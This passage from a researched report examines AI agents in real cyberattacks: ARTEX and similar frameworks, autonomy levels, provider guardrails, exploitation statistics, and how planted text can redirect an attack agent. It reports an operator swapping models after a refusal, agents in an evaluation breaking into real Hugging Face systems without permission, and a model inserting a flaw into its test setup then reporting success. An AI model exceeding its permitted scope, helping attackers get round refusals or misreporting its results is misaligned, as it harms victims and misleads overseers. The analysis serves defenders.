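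It is less clear how much of each intrusion the agents handled. Google, as quoted by Otto, says that attackers had fully automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation" with no human in the loop. Otto's article extends this to every stage of the intrusion. Lazzaroni (2026), in *Google découvre une véritable usine à pirater pilotée par l'IA*, writes more cautiously that the system could link its operations together with limited human intervention. Google's narrower wording is the safest to rely on. The stolen data shows that someone broke into those sites, but it does not prove that the agents carried out each theft, because the server that held the data and exploit_agent also held ordinary attack scripts that a person could have run. Otto gives no number of victims and no success rate.

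Both outlets report Google as saying that agents left to act without restriction leave a noisy trail, which makes them easier to detect. The November report also describes agents with narrower jobs. An intruder at an American aerospace organisation used a published attack framework called CAIRN, and another attacker adapted one called PentAGI to scan organisations in Asia for vulnerabilities between late August and early October. Riley says these frameworks automate individual steps of live intrusions.

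### Why Google's answer changed

In September, two months before it announced exploit_agent, Google said it had not seen a fully autonomous attack. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* quotes a passage from the September report that describes "highly autonomous systems" making decisions without human oversight. Whether that report conflicts with the later one on exploit_agent depends on what Google denied in September, and news accounts differ on this. SiliconANGLE reported that Google had seen no fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. CyberInsider reported a narrower denial, that Google had seen no pipelines that discovered and exploited zero-days against real targets without human involvement.

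The narrower version of Google's denial fits the other evidence better. By September, Unit 42 had published its account of knaithe's agent, which chose and attacked real servers with no recorded instructions after the first. That would count against the broad denial, unless Google meant only attacks that its own researchers had observed or attacks that succeeded. It is consistent with the narrower denial because the agent used public exploits for known flaws.

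Google's change of position rests partly on new evidence. exploit_agent wrote its own exploits and ran them, and Google found it alongside data from real victims. The systems in the earlier cases did less by themselves. knaithe's agent had downloaded exploits that other people wrote, and the six-hour operation began only after an attacker had broken into a cloud account.

The second part is the type of vulnerability. exploit_agent works from patches, so it attacks n-days. According to Riley, Google believes attackers may find n-days a more efficient use of language models because the material to examine is finite. If the September denial was about systems that discover and exploit zero-days, Google could say in November that it had seen an unattended system turn patches into attacks without contradicting that denial.

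### How far each case ran without a person

The table uses the three degrees of autonomy defined earlier, from a person asking a model for help (first) to a pipeline running unattended (third). It has two rows for knaithe because the agent and the attacker worked separately and got different results.

| Case | What ran without a person | What people did | Result | Degree of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
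| knaithe's agent | Choosing a product, finding targets, trying exploits | Set the initial task | No break-in | Third |
| knaithe's manual campaigns | Nothing confirmed | Scanned and attacked with ordinary tools, perhaps with a model's help in writing exploits | Data from three organisations; commands run on 11 servers | First at most |
| Taiwan government | Mapping systems, guessing passwords, choosing techniques | Chose the targets, built the framework, carried out some manual operations | 85 accounts; more than 2,564 personnel records | Second, with long unattended stretches |
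| Six-hour credential theft | Scanning, collecting credentials, fixing errors | Broke into the cloud account, set up the agents | Thousands of credentials | Third, once the attacker was inside the cloud account |
| exploit_agent | Comparing patches, writing exploits, running them | Built and configured the system | Victim data on the server, mostly pointing to French websites | Third for finding and exploiting flaws; unclear for the theft of data |

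## Which tools and models do attackers run, and can they be cut off?

The group behind GTG-1002 had to build its own harness. By the second half of 2026, many attackers instead downloaded a finished attack framework, connected it to a model someone else had trained, and typed in a goal. They depend on other people's code and usually on another company's model, so in principle someone could withdraw either one.

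### Why attackers use testing software

Software that automates penetration testing does most of what an intruder needs. *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), from Cisco's threat research group Talos, describes frameworks that chain together reconnaissance, vulnerability tests and follow-on steps. The frameworks use free scanning programs and outside services that map the internet, solve CAPTCHAs or supply leaked passwords. An intruder who downloads such a package saves months of engineering and gets later improvements for free.

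An attacker running a penetration-testing framework can also make a more plausible claim to be doing authorised work than the GTG-1002 operators could. The model has no way to check whether the target's owner agreed to the test.

### ARTEX

The most widespread of these frameworks is ARTEX, which a developer using the name Autumn-27 published on GitHub in July 2026. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) dates the release to August, but the FBI and Cisco Talos give July. Greig also reports that the developer is Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer.

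An operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective in ordinary language. A planner agent breaks the objective into tasks, worker agents carry them out with security tools, and ARTEX records machines, findings and progress in a shared graph. ARTEX needs a separate model to run, and works with Claude, OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek and several others.

On 13 November the FBI issued a notice about ARTEX, which Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints. Since at least August, various attackers had used it against organisations in financial services, government, technology, defence, semiconductors, energy, healthcare, manufacturing, telecommunications and law. In some intrusions they got from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. The FBI singled out two campaigns:

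- Criminals attacked South Korean financial institutions and took personal information on about 67,000 people.
- Attackers compromised a cloud backup service run by ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' IT. They then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. The notice does not say how many of those attempts succeeded.

Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to Chinese state-backed hackers, according to Greig. Amazon found several groups with links to China using ARTEX. One used it to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges with live deepfake video. Cisco Talos found that ARTEX's users were mostly criminals after money and groups connected to China.

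The FBI thought ARTEX was especially good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals, old services and the servers behind mobile apps. A human team with limited time would probably try the main website first, whereas agents can try everything. The FBI expected the agents' heavy traffic to trigger alerts, but warned that defenders might not have time to respond before the agents finished.

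Parts of the notice summarise research by security companies, including the firm Censys' count of more than 1,600 exposed consoles, so it does not independently confirm all of their findings. The FBI added its own investigations to a second announcement on 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which called ARTEX one example of a broader shift. ("Super intelligence" there just means AI. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that an executive order requires the term.)

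### The breaches at American agencies

In November 2026 The New York Times reported that the CIA and at least two other spy agencies had discovered a breach of a system that analyses public material such as social media posts, satellite images and commercial data (republished in The Straits Times as *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information*, 2026). The New York Times' sources said that the breach exposed some unclassified information but did not put classified material at risk. Some sources believed that the hackers had used ARTEX. Investigators did not yet know who was responsible.

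On 4 December the newspaper reported that American officials now thought hackers tied to China were most likely behind it. Some officials and experts also thought it likely that China-linked hackers using ARTEX had hit the Department of Agriculture and the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police forces share. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) repeats this account, but its headline is more certain than the article, which notes that the significance of the breaches was unclear.

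The government has confirmed much less on the record:

- **The spy agencies.** An official at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, one of the three affected agencies, said there had been no disruption to critical capabilities. The CIA declined to comment.
- **The FBI database.** President Trump appeared to confirm the hack in a phone interview, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the FBI had "an incident".
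- **The Department of Agriculture.** It reported a cybersecurity incident affecting its systems, as Skinner notes.
- **Attack frameworks in general.** CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) confirms that the agency responded to "numerous incidents" involving ARTEX and similar tools at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. It names no victims, and a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected, as Greig reported in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026).

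No agency has publicly said that ARTEX was used against the CIA, or that China was responsible. The FBI's December announcement lists government and law enforcement among the targets of AI-enabled attacks but doesn't name an agency or an attacker. CISA declined to comment when Reuters asked about the New York Times report, and the White House, the FBI and the Chinese embassy did not immediately reply, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). China routinely denies such accusations.

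In November, two of the newspaper's sources counted the use of ARTEX among the early signs pointing to China. By itself this is weak evidence, because anyone could download the tool and an English translation had been circulating for weeks. Officials may have better evidence that they have not published. SpyCloud, a security firm in Texas, also gave the newspaper research on a server that the hackers appeared to have rented.

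### Inside the operators' consoles

ARTEX has a web page, called a console, where the operator sets objectives and follows the agents' progress. *Inside ARTEX* (2026), by the Israeli security company Check Point, counted 2,557 systems that hosted or had once hosted a console, of which 1,608 were live and open to the internet. Ten had been set up so carelessly that anyone could read their entire databases. Check Point could therefore see which models the operators had chosen, what they had told the agents to do, and what the agents did.

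The operators only set a goal, checked progress or asked whether a target had been compromised, and occasionally changed the priorities. *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (Gibson, 2026) reports that in one cryptocurrency campaign, the agents worked on 292 objectives and exchanged 400,791 messages, about 1,370 per objective, without further prompting. This is better evidence of autonomy than Anthropic's inferences about GTG-1002, because Check Point searched the operator's own database for later instructions and found none.

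The same campaign earned the attacker nothing. The agents produced 230 findings, but they sometimes treated a successful reply from a web service as proof that they had stolen cryptocurrency. Claude had made similar mistakes in GTG-1002, where people checked the results. Without those checks, the agents in this campaign could continue after mistaking a failed theft for a successful one.

In some real break-ins across the ten consoles, agents ran their own code on victims' machines and got into exposed databases and cloud accounts. In one case they found and carried out a supply-chain attack, which means compromising a supplier to reach its customers. The FBI describes agents using exposed cloud credentials to alter a system that distributes iPhone apps, which may be the same case. Most campaigns were opportunistic and aimed at money, with targets such as gambling sites, payment services and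 cryptocurrency traders.

Ten consoles are less than 1% of those Check Point found online, and the operators of these ten had left their databases open. More careful state-backed groups may supervise their agents more closely.

### After the withdrawal

ARTEX's developer removed the code from GitHub on 8 October 2026, after reports that criminals were using it. He said he had intended it for authorised testing within agreed limits, denied responsibility for crimes committed with it, and announced that the project would become closed source.

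Researchers at the security company Intezer then searched records of the public internet for a browser-tab icon shared by every version of ARTEX they knew of, including renamed ones. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that they found 8,427 exposed consoles between 1 June and 24 November. Of these, 7,596, or 90 percent, first appeared after the developer had removed the code.

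The number of new consoles rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal. Someone posted an English translation on GitHub the same day the original disappeared. By 24 November, other users had made more than 6,900 copies (forks) of it. There is also a commercial version, ARTEX PRO.

These figures do not measure how many attackers use ARTEX. The researchers counted internet addresses, so a console that moved to a new server was counted twice. Many of the consoles, though it is unknown how many, belonged to security researchers and to "red teams", the testers that organisations employ to attack their own systems. Press coverage of ARTEX probably attracted these users as well as criminals. The count also missed consoles behind firewalls and any version with a different icon.

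Half of the consoles stayed reachable for 8 days or less, and 1,458 lasted 30 days or more. About 4,200 were online in the last week of the data. The total of 8,427 therefore includes many that people tried briefly and then switched off or moved.

The Hacker News says that withdrawing the code was meant to slow ARTEX down and that "the opposite happened". The count supports only the weaker claim that withdrawal failed to stop the spread. Adoption was already accelerating. Fewer than 10 consoles a week appeared in August, so most of the 831 that appeared before 8 October must have dated from September or early October. The count can't show how fast ARTEX would have spread if the developer had left the code up.

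The withdrawal was also only partial, because the developer removed just his own copy. Other people's copies stayed on GitHub, where the English translation was gaining a new fork about every two minutes on 20 November. The result is weak evidence of what would happen if GitHub removed every copy it could find, or if a developer withdrew a tool in its first week.

### The other frameworks

CISA's alert of 30 November names four frameworks besides ARTEX. Removing any one of them would leave an attacker with several alternatives.

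| Framework | What sets it apart | Reported use by attackers |
|---|---|---|
| PentAGI | A web page shows the agents' attack as a graph; Cisco Talos found more than 700 copies reachable online | An attacker adapted it to scan organisations in Asia |
| CAIRN | Can automate individual steps of an intrusion | An intruder used it at an American aerospace organisation |
| HexStrike AI | Connects hacking tools to AI programs people already use, such as Claude Code | CISA lists it among frameworks used in intrusions |
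| CyberStrikeAI | Runs on the attacker's server, as ARTEX does | CISA lists it among frameworks used in intrusions |

Strix, another open-source framework, has agents confirm suspected flaws by trying to exploit them. The suspected Chinese group that targeted a Japanese technology firm, in the campaign Google reported in May, combined two frameworks with different strengths. Attackers later used ARTEX against Japanese targets too, and Greig reports that attacks on Japanese and South Korean financial institutions caused national scandals in both countries.

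Intezer found far more consoles for ARTEX than for any comparable framework, but its totals for PentAGI and CAIRN are too low because both were online before the counting began. The count also misses tools without a console, such as Hephaestus, a framework that Cisco Talos says attackers run from a command line and control through Telegram.

The variety makes it hard to block attacks by recognising the tool. Frameworks such as ARTEX run on the attacker's server and leave no copy on the victim's machine. ReversingLabs, another security company, studied 184 builds from 11 forks of ARTEX and found agents replacing blocked internet addresses within minutes, according to The Hacker News. A list of known addresses can still help an organisation find past intrusions in its records, but it soon stops being useful for keeping attackers out. CISA instead recommends measures that work against any framework,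 such as installing patches, putting fewer systems on the internet and limiting accounts to the permissions they need.

### Which models the attackers choose

Most of the models in Check Point's ten databases were Chinese, and the DeepSeek Flash family appeared most often. The FBI's notice says much the same, perhaps drawing on Check Point's work from the week before. It says DeepSeek's models are popular because they are capable and fairly cheap, and because they showed no "observable guardrails" when the operator presented the work as penetration testing.

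Price matters more for agents than for chatbots. Each turn of an agent's loop is a new call to the model, so a campaign with 400,791 messages can become expensive. Some attackers avoid the bill by stealing keys to AI services, the codes that let a program use a paid account. Amazon described a large operation that used ARTEX to steal these keys, then used them for the model calls its agents needed to find more.

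Three of the ten consoles had American models configured. Check Point saw guardrails triggered for only one operator, who was using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and then switched to more permissive Chinese models. The refusal stopped Anthropic's model from contributing, but ARTEX can use many different models, so the attacker kept the tools, the objectives and the record of what the agents had already found. Three consoles are too few to conclude that Opus refuses more often than other American models.

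### What a provider can see and block

Attackers can reach a model in three ways, and the model's developer has a different amount of control over each.

When attackers use a model through an account with its developer, they send every prompt to the company's servers, including scan results and any passwords the agent has found. The company can refuse a request, ban the account, warn the victims and share what it has learned with other firms. Anthropic's study of banned accounts and Google's disruption of the Iranian group that used Gemini both depended on access to this data.

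A banned attacker can often open another account under a false name. A company that examines one request at a time may also miss an attack split across many requests, as GTG-1002 was, and no company can see any part of an attack that runs on a competitor's model.

When an attacker uses a **stolen key**, the developer still sees the prompts, but they arrive under a real customer's name. Checking the identity of new customers does not help, because the real customer has already passed the check. The developer has to notice that the account's behaviour has changed, or the customer has to notice the bill. Cancelling the key stops the attacker only until they get another one, and in the operation Amazon described, the attacker used agents to find more keys.

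DeepSeek and some other developers publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. DeepSeek can see the prompts attackers send to its own service, much as Anthropic can see those sent to Claude. But if attackers run the model on their own machines, DeepSeek can't see their prompts, has no account to ban, and can't recall the copy or add guardrails to it later. Attackers can also train their copy further to remove its refusals.

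It is unclear how many attackers have done this. Check Point has published the names of the models on the ten consoles but not who was hosting them. A DeepSeek model, for example, could have been running on DeepSeek's servers, another company's, or the attacker's. An operator who has both commercial and local models, as exploit_agent's operator did, could keep working if a provider closed the commercial account.

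Local models also leave researchers with less evidence, because the record of what the agent did stays on the attacker's machines. Investigators see it only if someone seizes the server or the attacker leaves it unsecured. The target can still see the agent's traffic. Joe Lin, head of Twenty, an American company that builds offensive cyber tools, said that attackers who use ARTEX to go fast are "trading off on stealth", according to Constantin.

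A state that stole one of the most capable closed models could run it as privately as an open-weight one, outside the developer's control. On 4 December the Financial Times reported, citing security reviews, that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models remained vulnerable to sophisticated state-backed hackers. Anthropic replied that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had done the reviews without access to Anthropic's systems, according to AsiaOne.

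### Should anyone publish such tools?

Defenders also use these frameworks. An organisation that runs one against its own network can find a forgotten supplier portal before a criminal does, without paying a specialist team for every test. In its December announcement, the FBI notes that traditional penetration tests happen only periodically and measure resistance to attacks at human speed, and it recommends adding automated testing. It does not say the tools must be open source, but free ones are the easiest for a small organisation to obtain.

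Publishing a framework's code also makes it easier for researchers to install it, watch how it behaves and write rules to detect it. Intezer could count ARTEX consoles because every version it knew of used the same icon, and the FBI listed the word "artex" among the traces the tool may leave in a victim's logs. Attackers can change such details in their own copies, which limits this benefit.

Publishing ARTEX gave attackers a tool that many of them could not have built. The FBI says it lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on many targets at once. Cisco Talos thinks the open release and the copies that followed "almost certainly" helped different groups adopt it. Talos also notes that public reports documented both criminal and targeted attacks within weeks. Defenders had little time to benefit first. A tester can find a flaw in an afternoon, but the organisation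 still has to fix it, while an attacker can use it at once.

Publishing a small improvement to tools that attackers already have is easier to justify than publishing a package that removes most of the work. PentAGI and CAIRN were available before ARTEX, so attackers would still have had agents if ARTEX had been kept private. But ARTEX spread much faster than either, which suggests that people found it more effective or just easier to start using.

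A developer who worries about misuse can hold code back, sell it only to customers whose identity they have checked, or publish it. The choice matters most before release. By 30 October, three weeks after the original ARTEX code was taken down, Google and Mandiant were publishing advice on defending against intrusions that use ARTEX and similar tools (Google, *ARTEX and Friends*, 2026).

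## How much does automation add to what attackers could already do?

An agent could make attacks faster, let an attacker try more targets, supply skills the attacker lacks, or do things no human team could do. There is fairly good evidence that agents save time and let attackers try more targets. The evidence on skill is mixed, and few publicly documented attacks were beyond the ability of skilled people.

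### A test against professionals

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had AI agents and ten professional penetration testers attack the same live network, which belonged to a large research university's computer science department and contained about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 and an ordinary student account, and agreed to work for at least ten hours. The researchers watched the agents throughout, ready to stop them if something went wrong.

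Every valid finding earned points for seriousness, from 8 for a critical flaw down to 1 for a minor piece of information, and for how difficult the flaw was to find and exploit. Testers who only confirmed that a flaw existed lost a fifth of the exploitation points instead of gaining them. For example, if a critical flaw was worth 5 points for detection and 5 for exploitation, a tester who exploited it would get 18 points and one who only confirmed it would get 12.

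The researchers also entered ARTEMIS, a harness they had built. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns tasks to other agents, and a separate component checks their findings before submission. The researchers ran it once with OpenAI's GPT-5 and once with a mixture of models from several companies.

| Rank of 15 | Participant | Findings submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
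| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. The harness made a large difference, since GPT-5 scored almost three times as high in ARTEMIS as in CyAgent, an older research harness. Three other systems found nothing. Claude Code and one research system refused the task, and the third got stuck in early reconnaissance.

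The agents made more false reports than the professionals. Eight of the ten professionals submitted only valid findings, while five of the GPT-5 version's eleven findings were wrong. False reports matter less to a criminal, who can often just try the next machine, than to an organisation, which has to investigate each one. They still hurt criminals who don't check them, as in the ARTEX campaign, where agents mistook failed cryptocurrency thefts for successes.

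Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional tester. The version that came second may not have been one of the $18 versions.

The researchers designed both the scoring system and the agent that scored highest. The sample of ten people was small. Everyone had permission to be on the network, so the study did not measure whether defenders would have caught them. But the models are now several generations old, and current ones would probably do better.

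### Speed

Security firms measure attackers' speed by the "time to exploit", the number of days between a patch and the first known attack on the flaw it fixes. Mandiant's average can be negative because attacks on a zero-day begin before there is a patch. Suppose attackers first exploit one flaw 40 days before its patch, and three others 3, 5 and 12 days after their patches. The average is −5 days, even though three of the four flaws were first exploited after they were patched.

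One long-running secret attack can therefore pull the average below zero, and so can finding out that an attack began earlier than investigators thought. A falling average does not by itself show that attackers have become faster at turning patches into exploits, the step that models are best placed to speed up.

The figure also depends on what counts as an attack. On 21 October 2026, developers patched two serious flaws, which the press called PHP2Shell, in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. Arghire (2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*) dates the first attempts to 17 October, which gives a time to exploit of −4 days. But two days after the patch, dozens of experts told Greig (2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability*) that no attempt had succeeded. Reports of successful attacks had appeared by 29 October,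 so if only successes count, the known time to exploit could be as long as eight days.

Attackers now exploit some flaws within days of disclosure. An AI research agent called Hacktron found one such flaw for defenders, in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven. This example does not establish that the attackers used AI to exploit the flaw.

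Fast attacks also predate language models. The developer Elias Taylor says that criminals began attacking flaws such as Heartbleed and Shellshock, both from 2014, as soon as they made the news (Taylor, *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability*, 2026). Those flaws were easy to exploit, and how quickly attackers can exploit a flaw depends heavily on its difficulty. A fair comparison would therefore need similarly difficult flaws from before and after attackers had agents.

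In the university test, the best agent, ARTEMIS, was no faster than the best people. It produced nine valid findings in the ten hours that counted, while two professionals produced thirteen each. Codex could keep working for less than 20 minutes and CyAgent for just under two hours, and both found less. ARTEMIS's advantages were that it could work for long periods and follow several leads at once, running up to eight agents in parallel.

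That makes the times from real intrusions more plausible, such as under six hours for the credential theft and under three for the ARTEX attacks. No one has published times for human crews attacking the same victims, so we don't know how many hours the agents saved.

The time saved matters only if defenders would otherwise have acted first, and many defenders are slow. The day after the PHP patches, the security firm Censys counted more than 41 million internet-facing services running affected versions and about 1 million running a fixed one. An attacker who needed another week to build an exploit would still have had plenty of targets.

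### Number of targets

An attacker's expected number of break-ins is the number of targets multiplied by the share of attempts that succeed. At a hypothetical success rate of 0.1 percent, an agent that attacked 170,000 targets would break into 170 of them. A skilled crew that chose 50 targets and broke into a fifth of them would have 10 victims, so the agent would have 17 times as many despite its much lower success rate.

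Low success rates in tests are therefore only mildly reassuring. The crew's ten victims may be worth more than the agent's 170, but a criminal looking for passwords or ransom payments often doesn't care who the victims are.

The arithmetic assumes that the success rate stays the same as the number of targets grows, but it may not, because the same obstacle can stop an exploit everywhere. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that the internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts to exploit the PHP flaws, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked by 22 October. Knaithe's agent had the same problem on a smaller scale when none of the n8n systems it examined had the open form its exploit needed.

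Ordinary scripts could already reach millions of machines. An agent can adapt, so it can succeed more often on systems where a fixed script would fail. It can also sort what it steals, which is useful to attackers who break into 170 organisations and need to find out which of them have anything valuable.

Agents cost more per target than scripts do, but some attackers make their victims pay for the computing, so even a very low success rate can be profitable. In April 2026 Mandiant found an attacker using hijacked cloud accounts to rent powerful processors for AI work, and a Chinese group that attacked American medical facilities ran its own model in compromised cloud accounts (ITPro, *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*).

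### Skill and the failed PHP exploits

The PHP flaws were a natural test of how much skill a model can replace. The patches were public, the potential rewards were very large, and anyone could ask a model to work out an exploit from the fix. Otto reports that Google found hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, most of which did not work and were probably written by AI. Taylor, writing on the day of the patch, put the number on GitHub in the thousands.

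Taylor tried to explain why so many people believed they had a working exploit. Many of the published programs worked only against a test server that had another serious hole. In some cases the model had added that hole while setting up the test, then reported success. Someone who understood the code would notice this, but the people who relied most on the model were the least able to check its work.

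Attackers also faced a technical obstacle called address space layout randomisation, a protection in which the operating system changes where a program keeps its data in memory each time the program starts. An exploit that depends on finding something at a particular memory address then usually fails, unless the attacker can work out the new location. Many of the public exploits worked only in laboratory settings that avoided this problem.

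Skilled people did get past the protection. Spencer McIntyre of the security firm VulnCheck told Greig that his team had developed a way around it, and that this was "far from trivial". By 29 October the monitoring company GreyNoise had counted at least six successful exploitations (Greig, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, 2026). Dream, the company that reported the Taiwan intrusion, described a suspected Chinese campaign that combined the PHP flaws with one in Linux to take full control of firewalls. It recovered an exploit that the attackers had tailored to that particular firewall.

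AI seems to have helped in some of the successful attacks. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes the suspected Chinese campaign's exploit chain as AI-assisted. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports signs of agents in a breach of a European government body, where attackers reached password data and the secrets used for its two-factor logins. Attacks on ordinary websites were less successful. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (2026) reports that no one had compromised a site running WordPress, the popular publishing software, by 30 October.

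Models did not give everyone a working exploit for a difficult flaw, at least in the first days, but they may have helped people who were already skilled. This is consistent with the FBI's view that ARTEX lets people with little expertise run complex attacks, because most intrusions rely on stolen passwords, known exploits and neglected systems. An agent can handle much of that work without developing a new exploit.

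A smaller experiment by Lin and colleagues also suggests that expertise still helps. They gave an agent hints of varying detail about four known flaws. It found three with the most detailed hints and one when told only which machine to examine. The agent could often exploit a weakness once someone had guided it there. The researchers ran each condition only once, so the results could easily be partly luck. To test how an agent affects beginners, researchers would need to give them the same targets with and without one, whereas this study compared professionals with agents working alone.

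### New capability and the rise in zero-days

Agents have clearly given some criminals abilities they didn't have before, but it is harder to find an attack that no group of skilled people could have carried out. Graham told Congress that GTG-1002 used only familiar techniques. Standard security testing could have found the flaws behind the Taiwan breaches.

Finding zero-days is the most likely exception, because it has always required rare expertise. Google believes that criminals used AI to develop the login exploit it reported in May. Anthropic's Firefox tests show that a newer model can do difficult exploit work under favourable conditions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. This is stronger evidence of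 capability than the university test, because no one had given the agents an account on the network or permission to enter. But criminals may not have access to the same models or be able to run so many agents, so the attack is weaker evidence of what they can do.

If attackers were finding many more zero-days with AI, the number of zero-day attacks should rise. Google's count has risen:

| Period | Zero-days exploited |
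|---|---|
| 2025 | 8 a month on average |
| Earlier in 2026 | 11 a month on average |
| August 2026 | 22 |

These numbers don't show that AI caused the increase. Google Threat Intelligence Group counts a zero-day the same way whether a person or a model found the flaw. The group also warns that its count may miss some cases and may change as it discovers past incidents. Better detection would raise the count even if attackers did nothing new.

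August is also only one month, and zero-days often come in clusters because one attack may need several and one group may use a whole collection at once. More buyers or more active spies could also raise the count without AI. *Zero-day exploits hit enterprises faster and harder*, a summary of Google's 2025 data on the news aggregator daily.dev, attributes more zero-days to commercial spyware companies than to states and reports that Chinese state groups had doubled their total.

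Google suggests that models may be more useful to attackers for known flaws (n-days) than for zero-days, but presents this only as a possibility. Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports figures for all exploited vulnerabilities from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). The total rose from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026. If the average of 11 zero-days a month covers the same eight months, exploited n-days rose from about 2.5 a month to about 7, which fits Google's suggestion.

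Defenders also use AI to find flaws, which affects the figures. Monthly disclosures roughly doubled from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Half of the flaws that Google identified as probably found by AI would let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26 percent of the rest. Google attributes much of this difference to researchers pointing their agents at critical systems. It calls the confirmed exploitation of AI-found flaws an early indicator rather than an established trend.

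The share of known security flaws that attackers exploit has barely changed. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had entered the public record by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI but found that the exploited share had stayed near 1.4 percent.

If attackers exploit a steady 1.4 percent of flaws, the number they exploit grows with the total, from 700 of 50,000 to 1,400 of 100,000. Google counted far fewer exploited flaws, with 127 in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, so the two companies must be using different criteria. Both sets of figures suggest that attackers are exploiting more flaws, but we can't tell from either how much of the increase is due to their use of AI.

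### What biases the public record

No one sees all the attacks. The developer of a closed model sees how people use it, and security companies see their customers' networks, their own decoys and whatever attackers leave exposed. Amazon's evidence of early attempts on the PHP flaws came from its decoy network.

The cases that become public probably make agents look clumsier than they are. Researchers found several of the best-documented operations because someone had left a server open. Unrestricted agents are noisy, so defenders are more likely to catch them than a patient intruder who uses a model sparingly. Victims may also keep quiet about attacks, especially if no law requires them to report.

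Commercial interests, however, often favor alarming findings, which can attract customers. Most of the figures above come from companies that sell security products, AI models or both. VulnCheck, for instance, criticized the public PHP exploits while announcing that its own team had built a better one. Some of the researchers behind the university test worked at Gray Swan AI, a security company. This doesn't make their findings wrong, and companies sometimes publish results that weaken their sales pitch. Google, for example, said that the rise in exploitation did not come from "a flood of new zero-days".

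Haste and loose wording add to the problem. Sophos announced that attackers had successfully exploited the PHP flaws, then retracted the claim and said it had seen only a small number of failed attempts. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Expel, told Greig that some firms used "exploitation" to mean targeted attacks by skilled groups, while others used it for large numbers of attempts with programs that didn't work. A headline that doesn't distinguish between the two can make millions of failed attempts look like many successful break-ins.

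It is also hard to prove that an attacker used AI. A victim's logs record the requests that arrived, but usually not whether a person, a script or an agent chose them. Investigators can be much more confident when they recover an agent's own files, as Unit 42 did with knaithe. Google says public data undercounts vulnerabilities found by AI. Attackers have even less reason than legitimate researchers to reveal how they found a flaw.

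Measuring the effect of AI will probably get harder as more attackers adopt it. John Hultquist of Google said in September that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity", according to ITPro. If he is right, researchers can no longer compare current attackers who use AI with those who don't. They would have to rely on older attacks, which involved different software and defences, or on controlled tests like the one at the university.

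## Why can text planted by a target misdirect an attack agent?

To adapt to its target, an attack agent must use the target's text to choose its next step, so the target can interfere with the agent by planting text.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prompt that the harness assembles before each call is one sequence of tokens: the standing instructions (*s*), the operator's goal (*g*), and the results of every tool used so far (*r₁* to *rₙ*). The model then computes how likely each possible token is to come next:

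P(next token | *s*, *g*, *r₁*, *r₂*, …, *rₙ*)

Software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats the calculation until the model has produced an answer or a command. The operator's goal and the target's web page both go into this calculation as tokens. Developers put special markers around each part to show whether it came from the user or from a tool, but the markers are tokens too, and the model learned what they mean from examples. Training makes the model likely to treat a web page as material to work on rather than as instructions to follow, but it can't guarantee this for every page someone might write.

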